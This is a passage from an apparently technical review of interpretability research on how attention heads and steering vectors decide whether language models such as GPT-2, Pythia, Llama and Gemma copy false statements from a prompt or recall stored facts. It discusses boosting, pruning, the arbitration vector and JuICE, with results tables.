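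They also repeated the boosting with all nine combinations of their three sentence patterns. The table shows how many of 10,000 prompts GPT-2 small completed with the fact when they scaled the two weights by different factors.

| Pattern of the false statement, then of the sentence to complete | Unmodified | Factor 5 | Factor 10 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, plain | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
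| Plain, "Consider" | 603 | 6,175 | 3,924 | 13 |
| Plain, "Many people know" | 749 | 6,066 | 3,474 | 5 |
| "Consider", plain | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |
| "Consider", "Consider" | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |
| "Consider", "Many people know" | 259 | 5,636 | 4,794 | 12 |
| "Many people know", plain | 1,928 | 6,988 | 3,817 | 2 |
| "Many people know", "Consider" | 761 | 6,126 | 3,264 | 3 |
| "Many people know", "Many people know" | 10 | 2,990 | 3,297 | 15 |

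Boosting helps in every row, so the heads' effect isn't limited to the exact wording of the "Redefine" prompts. A factor of 10 works better than 5 when both sentences follow the same pattern, but 5 works better when the patterns differ. Campregher and colleagues' explanation is that an exact repetition makes the model copy more strongly, so it takes a larger factor to counteract the copying. When the copying is weaker, a factor of 10 is too high.

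At a factor of 100, the facts practically disappear. An attention weight of 0.4 on "Google" (an invented figure) becomes 40, although a head's weights normally add up to 1. The head's output then probably overwhelms the rest of the residual stream, including any support for "Apple". The rise and fall across the columns is what one would expect if the heads only lower one word's score. A component that supplied the fact might also break the model at a factor of 100, but smaller factors should first raise the fact's own score.

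Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the boost on their filtered prompts. With a factor of 5, the factual share rose from 5.0 to 46.2 per cent, close to the original result. They also tried the other five opening words. The percentages below exclude answers that were neither of the two words, and the last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Opening word | Factual share, unmodified | Factual share, boosted | Ratio of true to false answers grew by a factor of |
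|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | 6.4% | 49.1% | 14 |
| Validate | 6.3% | 50.2% | 15 |
| Redefine | 5.0% | 46.2% | 16 |
| Verify | 4.3% | 42.7% | 17 |
| Fact Check | 3.4% | 32.1% | 13 |
| Review | 1.9% | 30.8% | 23 |

Boosting the heads multiplies the ratio of true to false answers by between 13 and 23 across the six opening words, with the largest increase for "Review". The opening words therefore seem mainly to change the ratio before the boost, and the boost itself seems to have a similar effect on all six. Dotsinski and colleagues conclude instead that its effectiveness depends largely on the opening word, because the final share of true answers is 50 per cent for "Validate" and only 31 per cent for "Review", the lowest of the six.

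The boost looks less effective on prompts written as questions, such as "What company developed iPhone?", where it removed many more false answers than it added true ones. Without the boost, GPT-2 small gave 2,158 true answers and 2,171 false ones. With it, true answers rose by 593 to 2,751, while false answers fell by 1,996 to 175. The other 1,403 prompts now received neither answer, so the model gave the true answer to 64 per cent of all prompts. The figure is 94 per cent if those 1,403 prompts are left out.

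In the original format, the boost did turn most of the copied answers it removed into facts. It removed 2,617 false answers, added 2,418 true ones and left 199 prompts with some other word. The difference between the formats may be partly because the two sets contain partly different facts. It is probably also because many words can follow "Answer:", including "The" and "A", while "iPhone was developed by" almost has to be followed by a company. The question format therefore leaves more room for answers that are neither true nor false when copying is blocked.

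The effect is much weaker for some topics and in Llama 3.1 8B. Boosting the heads also makes GPT-2 worse at completing sentences when the statement in the prompt is true.

### Combining heads and removing them

Wiegman and colleagues found that boosting several fact-favouring heads in GPT-2 at once can add more factual answers than the sum of the gains from boosting each head separately.

Heads can show this kind of synergy without influencing each other. Suppose, for illustration, that "Google" leads "Apple" by 3 logits and that boosting either of two heads lowers "Google" by 2 logits. Boosting one head leaves "Google" ahead by 1, so the answer doesn't change. Boosting both puts "Apple" ahead by 1, which changes the answer even though the two heads' effects on the logits simply add. Comparing the changes in logits with the changes in answers would show whether the heads also influence each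 other.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed heads instead of boosting them. Their method, PH3, first uses path patching to find the heads responsible for selecting information. Path patching replaces what one component sends along a particular route with the value from a different prompt, which shows how much the answer depends on that route. PH3 then prunes selected heads, making the model rely more on its memory or more on the prompt, depending on the heads chosen. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) include PH3 among the methods they compare with their own in *To Copy or Not to Copy*.

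Pruning a head means multiplying its output by 0. This can't create outputs far larger than the model ever produced in training, so it avoids the kind of collapse seen at a factor of 100. But it also can't make a suppressing head suppress more, so favouring the fact by pruning requires removing heads that support the copied word. If self-repair works here as it did in the sentence about John and Mary, other heads will partly compensate, and pruning a copying head will weaken copying by less than that head's own contribution.

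### Steering the residual stream

Farahani and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates copying from recall. They began with pairs of sentences containing the same wrong answer. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one sentence falsely places the ridge in the Americas, and the other mentions the Americas in an unrelated context, as a source of heirloom seeds. They built 7,642 such examples covering 27 kinds of fact.

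At each layer, they averaged the model's internal vectors over all the relevant sentences and, separately, over all the irrelevant ones. Subtracting one average from the other gives what they call the arbitration vector:

$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}$$

They computed $v$ separately for three places in the prompt: the false word, the subject and the last token. Adding a positive multiple of $v$ at the false word should make the model treat that word as part of an irrelevant sentence and answer from memory. A negative multiple should make the model treat an irrelevant mention as an answer.

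The false word is the same in both sentences of a pair, so the vector can't simply encode "Americas". But it could encode grammar, because in the paper's printed examples the false word opens the irrelevant sentence and comes late in the relevant one. The vector still works on test prompts with different wording, so it probably doesn't encode only this difference.

Farahani and colleagues tested the vector on three instruction-tuned models with 1 or 2 billion weights, using questions from PopQA and EntityQuestions. They kept only questions for which the model could produce the true answer from memory and the false one when the prompt clearly stated it. They gave the model a confident false claim to test whether steering restores recall. When testing whether steering induces copying, they used a vague sentence, such as one saying that official logs include an entry for the false word.

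They tried strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 in each direction. Of those that didn't seriously damage the text, +30 worked best for recall and −3 for copying. The table shows the highest rate of exactly matching answers at any layer, with the vector added at the false word and the question placed before the statement.

| Model | Recall restored, PopQA | Recall restored, EntityQuestions | Copying induced, PopQA | Copying induced, EntityQuestions |
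|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 53% | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 74% | 46% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 36% | 15% | 17% |

(The paper's running text gives 42 instead of 53 per cent for Gemma2-2B and 54 instead of 46 for T5Gemma-2B.) Before steering, almost none of the answers after the confident false claim were true, so the recovery is considerable. It also shows that the models still had access to the fact when they copied the claim.

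The intervention made the model recall the true answer only when applied at the false word, and it worked best in early layers, such as layer 6 of Gemma2-2B. Adding the vector at the subject or the last token made the model copy less but did not bring back the true answer. The researchers could induce copying from all three positions, and this worked best in the middle or later layers.

Farahani and colleagues then examined activity inside Gemma2-2B on 1,434 PopQA prompts. After they added the vector at the false word, later layers attended less to that word and more to the subject, and the true answer became more probable than the copied one. They call this jamming. The MLP blocks seemed to support the true answer slightly more after attention had shifted to the subject, but this effect was statistically weak.

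Jamming stops later heads from reading the false word, whereas boosting L10H7 makes that head attend more to "Google", which lowers that word's score. Jamming may also let later heads extract the answer from the subject, which would explain why recall recovers better here than in GPT-2's boosted prompts. However, the models and questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

Two other groups had already found directions that control the choice. Minder, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned models on a task that required choosing between the prompt and prior knowledge. They then identified a one-dimensional subspace in one layer, meaning a single line through the space of possible vectors. Farahani and colleagues describe the model's position on that line as a continuous knob for how much it relies on the prompt. Many heads could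 still take part in the decision, since they could all read the same signal.

SpARE, a method from Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025), uses a sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's internal vector from a small number of entries in a large dictionary of directions. Farahani and colleagues report that some of these entries correlate with whether the model relies on the prompt or on its memory, and that changing them can bias the answer toward either source. SpARE can combine several of these entries, while the knob has only one dimension. Both methods control the general choice of source, whereas the arbitration vector can act on an individual word in the prompt.

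### Why has copying been easier to induce?

Farahani and colleagues subtitled their paper "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall". By "easier" they mean that copying needs a tenth of the strength, reduces fluency less and works from any of the three positions. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable. Perplexity rose sharply when they restored recall and only slightly when they induced copying.

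In all six comparisons in the table, the best success rate for recall is higher than the best for copying. But the two directions used different prompts, so these rates don't show which is easier. A sentence about official logs doesn't say that the false word answers the question, so it is reasonable for a model to ignore it. The tenfold difference in strength is also approximate, because the researchers tested no strengths between 3 and 30.

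The capitals test allows a fairer comparison, since Yu and colleagues changed the same head on the same prompts. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 lowered the share of true answers by 39 points, while boosting the output raised it by 7. These figures exaggerate the asymmetry, because the first change was stronger. A factor of −0.7 shifts the output by 1.7 times its normal size, whereas the boost, a factor of 1.5 according to the appendix, shifts it by only half its normal size. The asymmetry is probably real, though, because Yu and colleagues chose the factors for their effect on the 200 tuning prompts, and a stronger boost presumably did not work better.

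Copying is also simpler for the model than recalling a fact. To copy, the model only has to make a word already in the prompt more likely, and many heads can read that word directly. Recall requires it to build up the right associations at the subject, select one and carry it to the end of the prompt. Interfering with copying doesn't carry out these steps, so it only helps if the remembered answer is already the model's next most likely answer, and often it isn't. When the subject didn't contain the answer, GPT-2 with boosted heads gave some third word more often than the fact. Steering at the subject or the last token likewise reduced copying without restoring the fact.

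Yu and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that changing attention alone may not be enough because MLP blocks store much of what the model has learned. A late head can pass on only what earlier layers have prepared. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main limit, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that models of this size can recall most capitals. Strengthening the MLP blocks at the country's name together with L15H7 would test whether the fact is being lost before it reaches that head.

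Copying may also sustain itself once it begins. After L15H7 was reversed, most answers started by repeating the false sentence. Each repeated word lengthens the match with the prompt, and the results for different sentence patterns suggest that GPT-2 copies more when the match is longer. The words a model has just written give it no comparable help in recalling a capital.

Part of the asymmetry comes from the models' starting preferences. GPT-2 small nearly always copies in the "Redefine" prompts. Farahani and colleagues instructed their models to copy the shortest exact answer from the text whenever it was present, so restoring recall meant working against the instruction. They acknowledge that this wording may have shaped the boundary they studied. But a preference for copying can't explain all of the asymmetry, because Pythia-1.4b named the true capital more often than the false one before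 any intervention and was still easier to push towards copying.

Boosting two attention weights in GPT-2 small was enough to produce thousands of factual answers, raising their share from 4 to 50 per cent. This is less clear an exception than it looks, because in most of the prompts the model can copy the true answer from the subject once the heads have suppressed the false word. Pythia-6.9B, which had far fewer such prompts, gained only 20 percentage points from the same kind of boost.

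## Do the same heads matter for other facts and in larger models?

Reversing L15H7 in Pythia-1.4b nearly eliminated true answers about capitals. Yu and colleagues then tested the same change, without retuning it, on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact. They kept only prompts that the model answered truthfully when no falsehood came first. In these prompts, the second sentence paraphrased the first, as in "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". This time, reversing L15H7 made copied answers rarer instead of more common. True answers also became rarer, and the model more often produced something else. Boosting the copy-favouring head in layer 19 had the same result.

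Yu and colleagues think the reason is that L15H7 deals with geography. To see which words a head affects most, they split the matrix that turns what it reads into what it writes:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each term means that when the head's input contains the pattern $v_k$, the head writes the vector $u_k$ with strength $s_k$. When Yu and colleagues converted the strongest of these written vectors into vocabulary words, many of the words were geographical for L15H7 but not for the layer-19 head. L11H11, the alternative head that gave similar results on capitals, showed no geographical theme.

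This shows which words L15H7 acts on, but not whether it makes them more or less likely. Reversing the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so a head that suppresses copied place names could produce the same list as one that recalls capitals. Besides changing the topic, the CounterFact test replaced a question with an unfinished sentence and used a scaling factor chosen for capitals. Running the test on only the geographical statements in CounterFact would show how much the topic matters.

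### Topics where boosting works

In GPT-2 small, the fivefold boost of L10H7 and L11H10 makes the fact win in about half of the "Redefine" prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the original 10,000 prompts, which fell into 23 of 26 possible topics. After the boost, the fact won more often than the false word in only three topics: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecommunications. The model still mostly copied the false word in the other 20. The overall figure is as high as it is because more than half of the prompts are about vehicles or computers.

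These are also the prompts in which the model can usually copy the maker's name from the product's name. In prompts about arts and entertainment, the answer tends to be a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, which is rarely clear from the celebrity's or film's name.

Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that prompts on different topics activate different heads. The boosting results alone don't show this, because L10H7 and L11H10 could suppress the false word equally strongly on every topic and the model would still choose the fact less often wherever it can't copy the answer from the subject. The scores inside the model are better evidence, since the heads with the largest margins on the less common topics differed slightly from those in the full set. But the false word also scored higher throughout the network on these topics, so the same amount of suppression would reverse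 fewer answers.

They repeated the test on MQuAKE, a collection with more statements about arts, sport and law. GPT-2 small could recall so few of these facts that only 228 of 8,346 statements remained after filtering. Among the nine prompts about computers and electronics, the boost raised the number of true answers from two to eight. True answers also became noticeably more common for business and for arts and entertainment. Most other topics barely changed, and for people and society the model copied from the prompt more often. With so few prompts per topic, these differences could easily be due to chance.

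### Heads that average out to zero

Campregher and colleagues compared sets of 124 prompts that differed in either the category of the subject or the category of the answer, but not both. For example, "The official language of Australia" has a place as its subject and a language as its answer. In GPT-2 small, changing the category of the answer altered the heads' margins far more than changing the category of the subject. This fits the copy-suppression account, in which L10H7 lowers the score of a word it reads, whatever the sentence is about.

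The strongest heads in GPT-2 small vary in strength from one category to another, but whether they favour the remembered fact or the prompt's statement does not change. In Pythia-6.9B, several heads matter only for certain kinds of answer, and some favour the remembered fact in some categories and the prompt's statement in others.

| Head in Pythia-6.9B | Organisations | Locations | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
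| L16H17 | favours the copy | little effect | little effect |
| L19H31 | little effect | favours the copy | favours the copy |
| L21H7 | favours the fact | little effect | little effect |
| L20H18 | little effect | favours the fact | favours the fact |
| L24H5 | little effect | favours the copy | favours the fact |

L20H18 is one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues boosted in this model. Boosting it should therefore do little for questions about which company makes a product, even though those questions dominated the GPT-2 results.

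L24H5 would be easy to overlook in a search based on average margins. If a share $p_c$ of the prompts belongs to category $c$, and the head's average margin in that category is $\bar{\Delta}_c$, its overall average is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \sum_c p_c\, \bar{\Delta}_c$$

A head that raises the copied word's lead on some prompts and lowers it on others can average close to 0, just like a head that does nothing. L24H5 has an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.78, so its margin on a single prompt is usually far from its average. L18H10 also raises the lead on some prompts and lowers it on others, and its average is 0.00.

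The overall average also depends on the choice of prompts. L24H5 would appear to favour the fact on a test set with more questions about languages, and to favour copying on one with more questions about locations. Boosting it on a mixed set could change many individual answers while leaving the total about the same. Ranking heads by their average squared margin would find such cases, because positive and negative values would not cancel.

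It isn't clear why L24H5 favours the true answer in some categories and the false one in others. The words it writes most strongly are nearly all related to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. It may raise words such as "English" or "Australia" whether they are the true or the false answer. Which answer it favours in a category would then depend on how often such words are the true answer there. Swapping the true and false words in a set of prompts would test this, since the head's margin should change sign. The words a head writes aren't always informative, though. L21H7 matters for organisations, but its words concern food, clothing and hobbies.

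Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow. But they compared only two models, from different families and with different prompts, and they acknowledge that the idea needs testing on models of several sizes from one family.

### A weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B

Dotsinski and colleagues also ran the original tracing experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found hardly any support for either word in the first 15 layers. Both words' scores then rise slowly until about layer 20. The margins of the attention and MLP blocks stay close to zero until about layer 23 of 32. Both scores jump in the last layer, which accounts for roughly half of their final values.

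Only L27H20, which favours copying, has a large margin. Support for the fact is more spread out, with L28H15 and L31H14 contributing most. Dotsinski and colleagues switched off L27H20 and, separately, boosted the other two heads fivefold, but these interventions raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. In GPT-2 small, boosting two heads had raised it from 5 to 46 per cent.

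They suggest this may be because Llama spreads the work across many heads, so that no two matter much, or because logit inspection misses some influential heads.

The late start is weak evidence for either. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to 31 models, using 500 prompts about capitals for each condition. In every family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. The jump in the last layer may also be less important than it looks. If that layer raises the scores of "Apple" and "Google" equally, it doesn't affect which one is higher.

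*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) provides better evidence, from the closely related Llama 3 8B. It compares its own method with PH3, the pruning method from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024). The unmodified model gave the true answer 11.0 per cent of the time after a single false sentence, averaged over six kinds of fact. Pruning at most 15 of the model's 1,024 heads with PH3 raised this to 78.1 per cent.

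So a small group of heads can determine the outcome in a model of this type, though probably more than two. PH3 finds heads by testing how they affect the output, including through later components, and logit inspection misses these indirect effects. This makes the second explanation more plausible than the idea that the mechanism is spread evenly through the model. The comparison isn't exact, because PH3 removes a head's output at every position, whereas boosting changed only the attention from the last position to the false word. The prompts also differed. And Llama 3 8B is easy to sway even without changing its heads, since telling it to ignore the false sentence raised the share of true answers to 70.1 per cent.

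### Do heads keep their roles when the falsehood gets longer?

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* attributes the conflict to memory heads, which promote what the model has learned, and context heads, which promote what the prompt says. Li and colleagues doubted that individual heads have such fixed roles. They tested this on about 200 to 500 facts of each of six kinds: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders, and company headquarters. Fouilhé and colleagues reused these facts and call the collection ParaConflict.

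Each fact appears in three versions. The first contains no falsehood. The second puts one false sentence, such as one naming Beijing as the capital of France, before an unfinished copy of the same sentence, which the model has to complete. The third contains a whole paragraph that treats the false claim as true, such as one praising LeBron James's career in tennis, followed by a question and the beginning of an answer. Li and colleagues call the third version a coherent conflict. In Gemma, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, the average share of true answers falls from 78.1 per cent in the first version to 11.3 per cent in the second and 0.2 per cent in the third.

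They removed the attention block, the MLP block or both from each of Gemma's 26 layers in turn and measured how the probability of the true capital changed. Without a falsehood, nearly every removal lowered it. After the false sentence, some removals lowered it and others raised it, and after the paragraph, nearly every removal raised it. Removing a single block raised it in all three versions for only six attention blocks and one MLP block, and removing both blocks from a layer never raised it in all three.

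Part of this pattern may have little to do with the blocks' roles. When the true answer starts out very likely, its probability has little room to rise, so most kinds of damage will lower it. After the paragraph, that probability starts near zero and can hardly fall further. Measuring logits as well as probabilities would reduce this problem.

Results for individual heads are harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital after a single sentence, then removed the same heads after the paragraph. The table shows how much the probability changed in each case.

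| Head in Gemma | False capital, after sentence | True capital, after sentence | False capital, after paragraph | True capital, after paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

After the sentence, all four heads reduce copying. Li and colleagues call them context heads, which is confusing because the name suggests that they promote the prompt's answer, and removing such heads should reduce copying. After the paragraph, L9H3 and L13H5 support copying, and removing them makes the false capital less likely and the true one more likely. General damage to the model could explain the false capital's drop, but it is a less plausible explanation for the true one's rise.

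Fouilhé and colleagues describe this as heads switching roles after a slight change in the conflict, but the change isn't that slight, since the paragraphs repeat the false word three or four times and add a question. The finding comes from four heads in one model, tested on one kind of fact, but it still shows that the effect of removing a head can depend on the prompt as well as the topic. A plausible reason is that a late head takes its input from earlier layers, whose output is different after a long passage about Beijing.

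Removing more of the helpful heads together also did not always work better. After the false paragraph, the true answer had an average probability of 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when Li and colleagues removed the most helpful head and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but it was only 0.14 when they removed the top ten. They suggest that removing early heads changes what later heads receive, so a removal that helps in the intact model may do harm in the altered one. Some of the lower-ranked heads may also have been poor choices, because the ranking came from a small sample of prompts. By contrast, Wiegman and colleagues found that boosting several heads together in GPT-2 added more factual answers than boosting them separately did in total.

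### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", to deal with both problems. It first scales each head up or down and measures the effect on the desired answer, using only four examples. It then drops any head whose scaling hurts that answer in any version of the conflict and selects the best of the rest, five in the smaller models and ten in the larger ones.

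It then runs the model twice on the same prompt. The first run is normal and records the output $h_k$ of each selected head. In the second run, the head may produce a different output $h'_k$, and JuICE adds a multiple of the recorded one:

$$h'_k \leftarrow h'_k + \alpha h_k$$

The factor $\alpha$ is positive for heads that should have more influence and negative for those that should have less. Because the recorded outputs come from the unmodified model, changing one head doesn't affect the correction applied to the next.

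Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a theoretical model that has two layers, one attention head in each and no MLP blocks. It must both recall facts and continue repeated sequences. The first head marks which token came before each position. The second can read either the token to be copied or the subject, and it can produce an answer from both. With $C_1$ and $C_2$ controlling its attention to the copy and to the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ controlling how strongly it writes the two answers, the fact wins if

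$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

When the copy is winning, both heads support it, but deleting them also removes the model's ability to recall the fact, which depends on the second head. JuICE instead subtracts the heads' first-run outputs during a second run. Without the marks from the first head, the second head can no longer find the token to copy, so it reads the subject and outputs the fact. The correction subtracts only the second head's first-run output, which was mostly the copy.

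This proves that a single head can support both answers. Li and colleagues also show that training can produce such a head in a simplified setting. These results don't show that heads in large models usually work this way. L10H7 in GPT-2 small, for instance, suppresses the copied word but doesn't seem to supply the fact.

The table shows the average share of true answers for all six kinds of fact. PH3 used 200 examples to choose its heads. The single-run method is the same as JuICE except that it doesn't record outputs from a first run.

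| Model | Method | No falsehood | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Unmodified | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma | Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemma | PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma | Single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma | JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Unmodified | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Instruction to use memory | 82.5% | 55.0% | 19.8% |
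| Llama 2 7B | PH3 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Single run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

With JuICE, both models answer almost as well after a false paragraph as they do without any falsehood. In Gemma, JuICE beats PH3 by more than 30 percentage points, whether the prompt contains the false sentence or the false paragraph. In Llama 2, the two methods perform practically equally after the sentence, and JuICE is clearly better only after the paragraph.

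JuICE selected its heads using only facts about capitals, but the same heads also worked for the other five kinds of fact. In Gemma, the share of true answers about athletes' sports after a false sentence rose from 18.1 to 95.4 per cent. This seems to conflict with the evidence that heads specialise by topic, but copying may be less tied to a topic than recall is. L15H17, the strongest copy-favouring head in Pythia-6.9B, works across all categories, and the words associated with it mostly concern grammar. If JuICE mainly weakens heads like this one, it should work for many kinds of fact. However, some copy-favouring heads, such as L16H17 and L19H31, do specialise, and JuICE also strengthens other heads.

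Li and colleagues write that the heads PH3 finds using capitals transfer only to closely related facts, such as official languages, and fail for company headquarters. Their figures only partly support this. When a false sentence preceded a question about headquarters, PH3 raised the share of true answers from 1.1 to 74.0 per cent in Llama 2, but only to 22.4 per cent in Gemma. Transfer failed more clearly after the false paragraph, where Llama 2 reached only 12.1 per cent.

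JuICE can also make models follow the prompt more closely. Li and colleagues tested this on questions about altered documents and on tasks such as completing "Better late than" so that the quote ends in "early". JuICE raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 43.4 to 66.8 per cent. The largest gain, from 24.5 to 75.4 per cent, was on proverb endings, the task they had used to choose the heads. On the altered documents, JuICE scored 35.3 per cent, barely better than the 33.4 per cent achieved by instructing the model to rely on the text.

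Someone still has to decide whether the model should trust its memory or the prompt. None of the three versions of the facts includes a prompt with a true statement, so the experiments don't show whether using JuICE to favour memory makes answers worse when the prompt is correct. Boosting the fact-favouring heads in GPT-2 and Pythia did make such answers worse.

A separate study, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), tested JuICE on conflicts between two facts that a model learned in training. JuICE was the most reliable of the methods compared. In all four models tested, the conflict appeared in the last few layers and involved a small set of heads, though the number of heads varied by model. The study tentatively suggests that models have separate circuits for retrieving different pieces of knowledge, rather than a single circuit that settles every conflict.

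### When the question contains a picture

A model that accepts images can also be asked about a building or person in a picture. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave seven such models a false written statement, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, and then asked a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They used only cases in which the model could recognise the subject and recall the fact when nothing contradicted it.

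The table shows how often the models gave the remembered answer for two of the eight kinds of fact.

| Model | Building's country, named | Building's country, pictured | Artwork's artist, named | Artwork's artist, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2% | 83% | 6% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% | 3% | 13% | 7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 89% | 99% | 26% | 75% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 91% | 98% | 37% | 85% |
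| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 35% | 4% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81% | 83% | 24% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35% | 56% | 15% | 24% |

A picture makes the remembered answer more likely in every model except Gemma-3-27B. Size alone can't explain the exception, because the effect also appears in the largest Qwen model. The kind of fact matters too, since most of the models nearly always followed the false statement when the fact was a birth year, with or without a picture.

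To find out why, Paraselli and colleagues examined the smallest model of each family. They first removed the MLP blocks at the positions of the name or picture, five layers at a time. Removing early or middle blocks made the remembered answer much less likely when the question showed a picture, but had a much smaller effect when it gave a name.

They then blocked attention from the name's positions to the false statement. This made the remembered answer much more likely, but most of the gain disappeared when they also reset the MLP outputs at those positions to their values from the normal run. So when the subject appears by name, attending to the false statement apparently weakens the recall these MLP blocks would otherwise perform. When the subject appeared as a picture, blocking attention had only a small effect.

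The proposed reason is that the model needs several layers to turn a picture into something that resembles the corresponding name, and by then the early MLP blocks have retrieved the fact. Paraselli and colleagues tested this by taking the picture's vectors from a late layer and inserting them into the first layer. The model could then treat the picture almost like a name from the start, and the share of remembered answers fell towards the level for names.

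Having the models reason in writing before answering did not reliably close the gap between names and pictures. In Ministral-3-8B, reasoning cut the share of remembered answers from 32 to 2.5 per cent for names and from 62 to 33 per cent for pictures, so the difference stayed at about 30 points. Replacing the name in the false statement with the picture from the question worked better, presumably because the model could match the two immediately.

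This suppression reduces how much of the fact the model retrieves at the subject's position, whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 small lowers the copied word's score at the last position. Reading the scores at the last position would largely miss this reduction, which is another reason to suspect that the Llama 3.1 experiments overlooked something. Paraselli and colleagues did not identify individual heads, so it is unclear whether a few heads cause the suppression.

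### Larger models and assistants

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines single heads in a somewhat larger assistant model, Gemma 3-12B-IT, but on a different task, in which its answer changes when a "not" appears in the prompt. Restoring the outputs of five selected heads to their values without the negation shifted the balance between the original answer and the alternative by 21.4 per cent on a normalised scale. Five random heads from the same layers shifted it by 2.1 per cent on average. For one of the selected heads, L31H13, restoring only what it reads from the answer tokens made the original answer about 1.14 times as likely.

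Heads that push down a particular answer therefore also exist in a model of this size, though each may contribute only a little. In the 4-billion-weight version, the five selected heads shifted the balance by 29.5 per cent, but random heads shifted it by 12.0 per cent, so the selected heads stood out less clearly. Telling the model to reject an answer, as these prompts do, is different from contradicting a fact it knows, so the same heads may not matter in both cases.

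Most of the experiments on individual heads used models with between 117 million and 8 billion weights. Farahani and colleagues' steering experiments in 2026 still used models with 1 or 2 billion. DeepSeek V3, one of the assistants that Jeripity Venkata tested with false statements, has 671 billion. Its weights are public, so researchers with enough computing power could repeat the head experiments on it. The weights of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are not public, so outsiders can study only their answers.

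Training matters as well as size. GPT-2, Pythia and all six models in the JuICE experiments are base models. Dotsinski and colleagues are wary of applying their results to assistants, because further training teaches those models to treat a user's claims differently from their own output. Many assistants also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the fact and the false claim can both appear several times in the model's own text. In that case, the score at a single last position misses part of the decision.

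## Is "competition of mechanisms" the right description?

Ortu and colleagues use "competition of mechanisms" for an approach that looks at several mechanisms together and "traces how one of them becomes dominant in the final prediction". A year earlier, Yu and colleagues wrote of "competition within the model" between a memorised fact and a statement in the prompt.

In practice, Ortu and colleagues judge dominance by the output. If "Apple" is more probable than "Google", they count the factual mechanism as dominant, and the more prompts where this happens, the stronger they take that mechanism to be. So they describe boosting L10H7 and L11H10 as strengthening the factual mechanism, although they also found that these heads lower "Google" and don't raise "Apple". Their measure doesn't distinguish stronger recall from weaker copying.

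On one reading the phrase is trivially true. A model's probabilities sum to 1, so whatever makes "Google" more likely makes all other words together less likely. In that sense "mat" competes with "floor" after "The cat sat on the", and nobody would infer two mechanisms from that. To say more, the phrase has to make at least some of these claims:

1. **Separability.** Recall and copying are distinct processes, so damage to one can leave the other working.
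2. **Sufficiency.** Each can produce its answer without the other.
3. **Co-activity.** Both are at work on the same prompt.
4. **Inhibition.** One of them weakens the other.

A model could meet the conditions of separability, sufficiency and co-activity while only adding up scores and picking the highest, so inhibition is a stronger claim than those three.

### Two mechanisms, or two answers?

Copying and recall can each happen without the other. Induction heads can continue repeated sequences of random tokens, which involve no facts to recall, and models can complete "iPhone was developed by" when no false statement comes before it. Researchers have to intervene on the model to show that the two stay separate when both could act on the same prompt.

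The best evidence comes from JuICE, the run-twice method. It largely stopped Llama 2 7B from copying and apparently left its recall unharmed, since the model answered about as well after a false paragraph as without any falsehood. Evidence for the reverse case, damaged recall with intact copying, is weaker. When L15H7 was reversed, Pythia-1.4b still copied often and hardly ever gave the true capital, but the reversal may have worked by strengthening copying rather than damaging recall.

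The claim that there are two mechanisms is harder to defend. Chughtai and colleagues found several distinct mechanisms for recall, and Feucht and colleagues found two routes for copying. Two is the number of answers that researchers track. It may still be useful to group everything that supports "Apple" from memory under one name, but what is true of one mechanism in the group may not be true of the others.

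Campregher and colleagues found that the subject contains the true answer in most of the prompts, so even the two groups are hard to tell apart in GPT-2 small. With "Honda Aviator", the model may recall who makes it, or it may copy "Honda" from the subject, in which case the contest is between two copied answers. Either process would produce "Honda", so we can't tell from these prompts which one the model used.

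### Does each one work alone?

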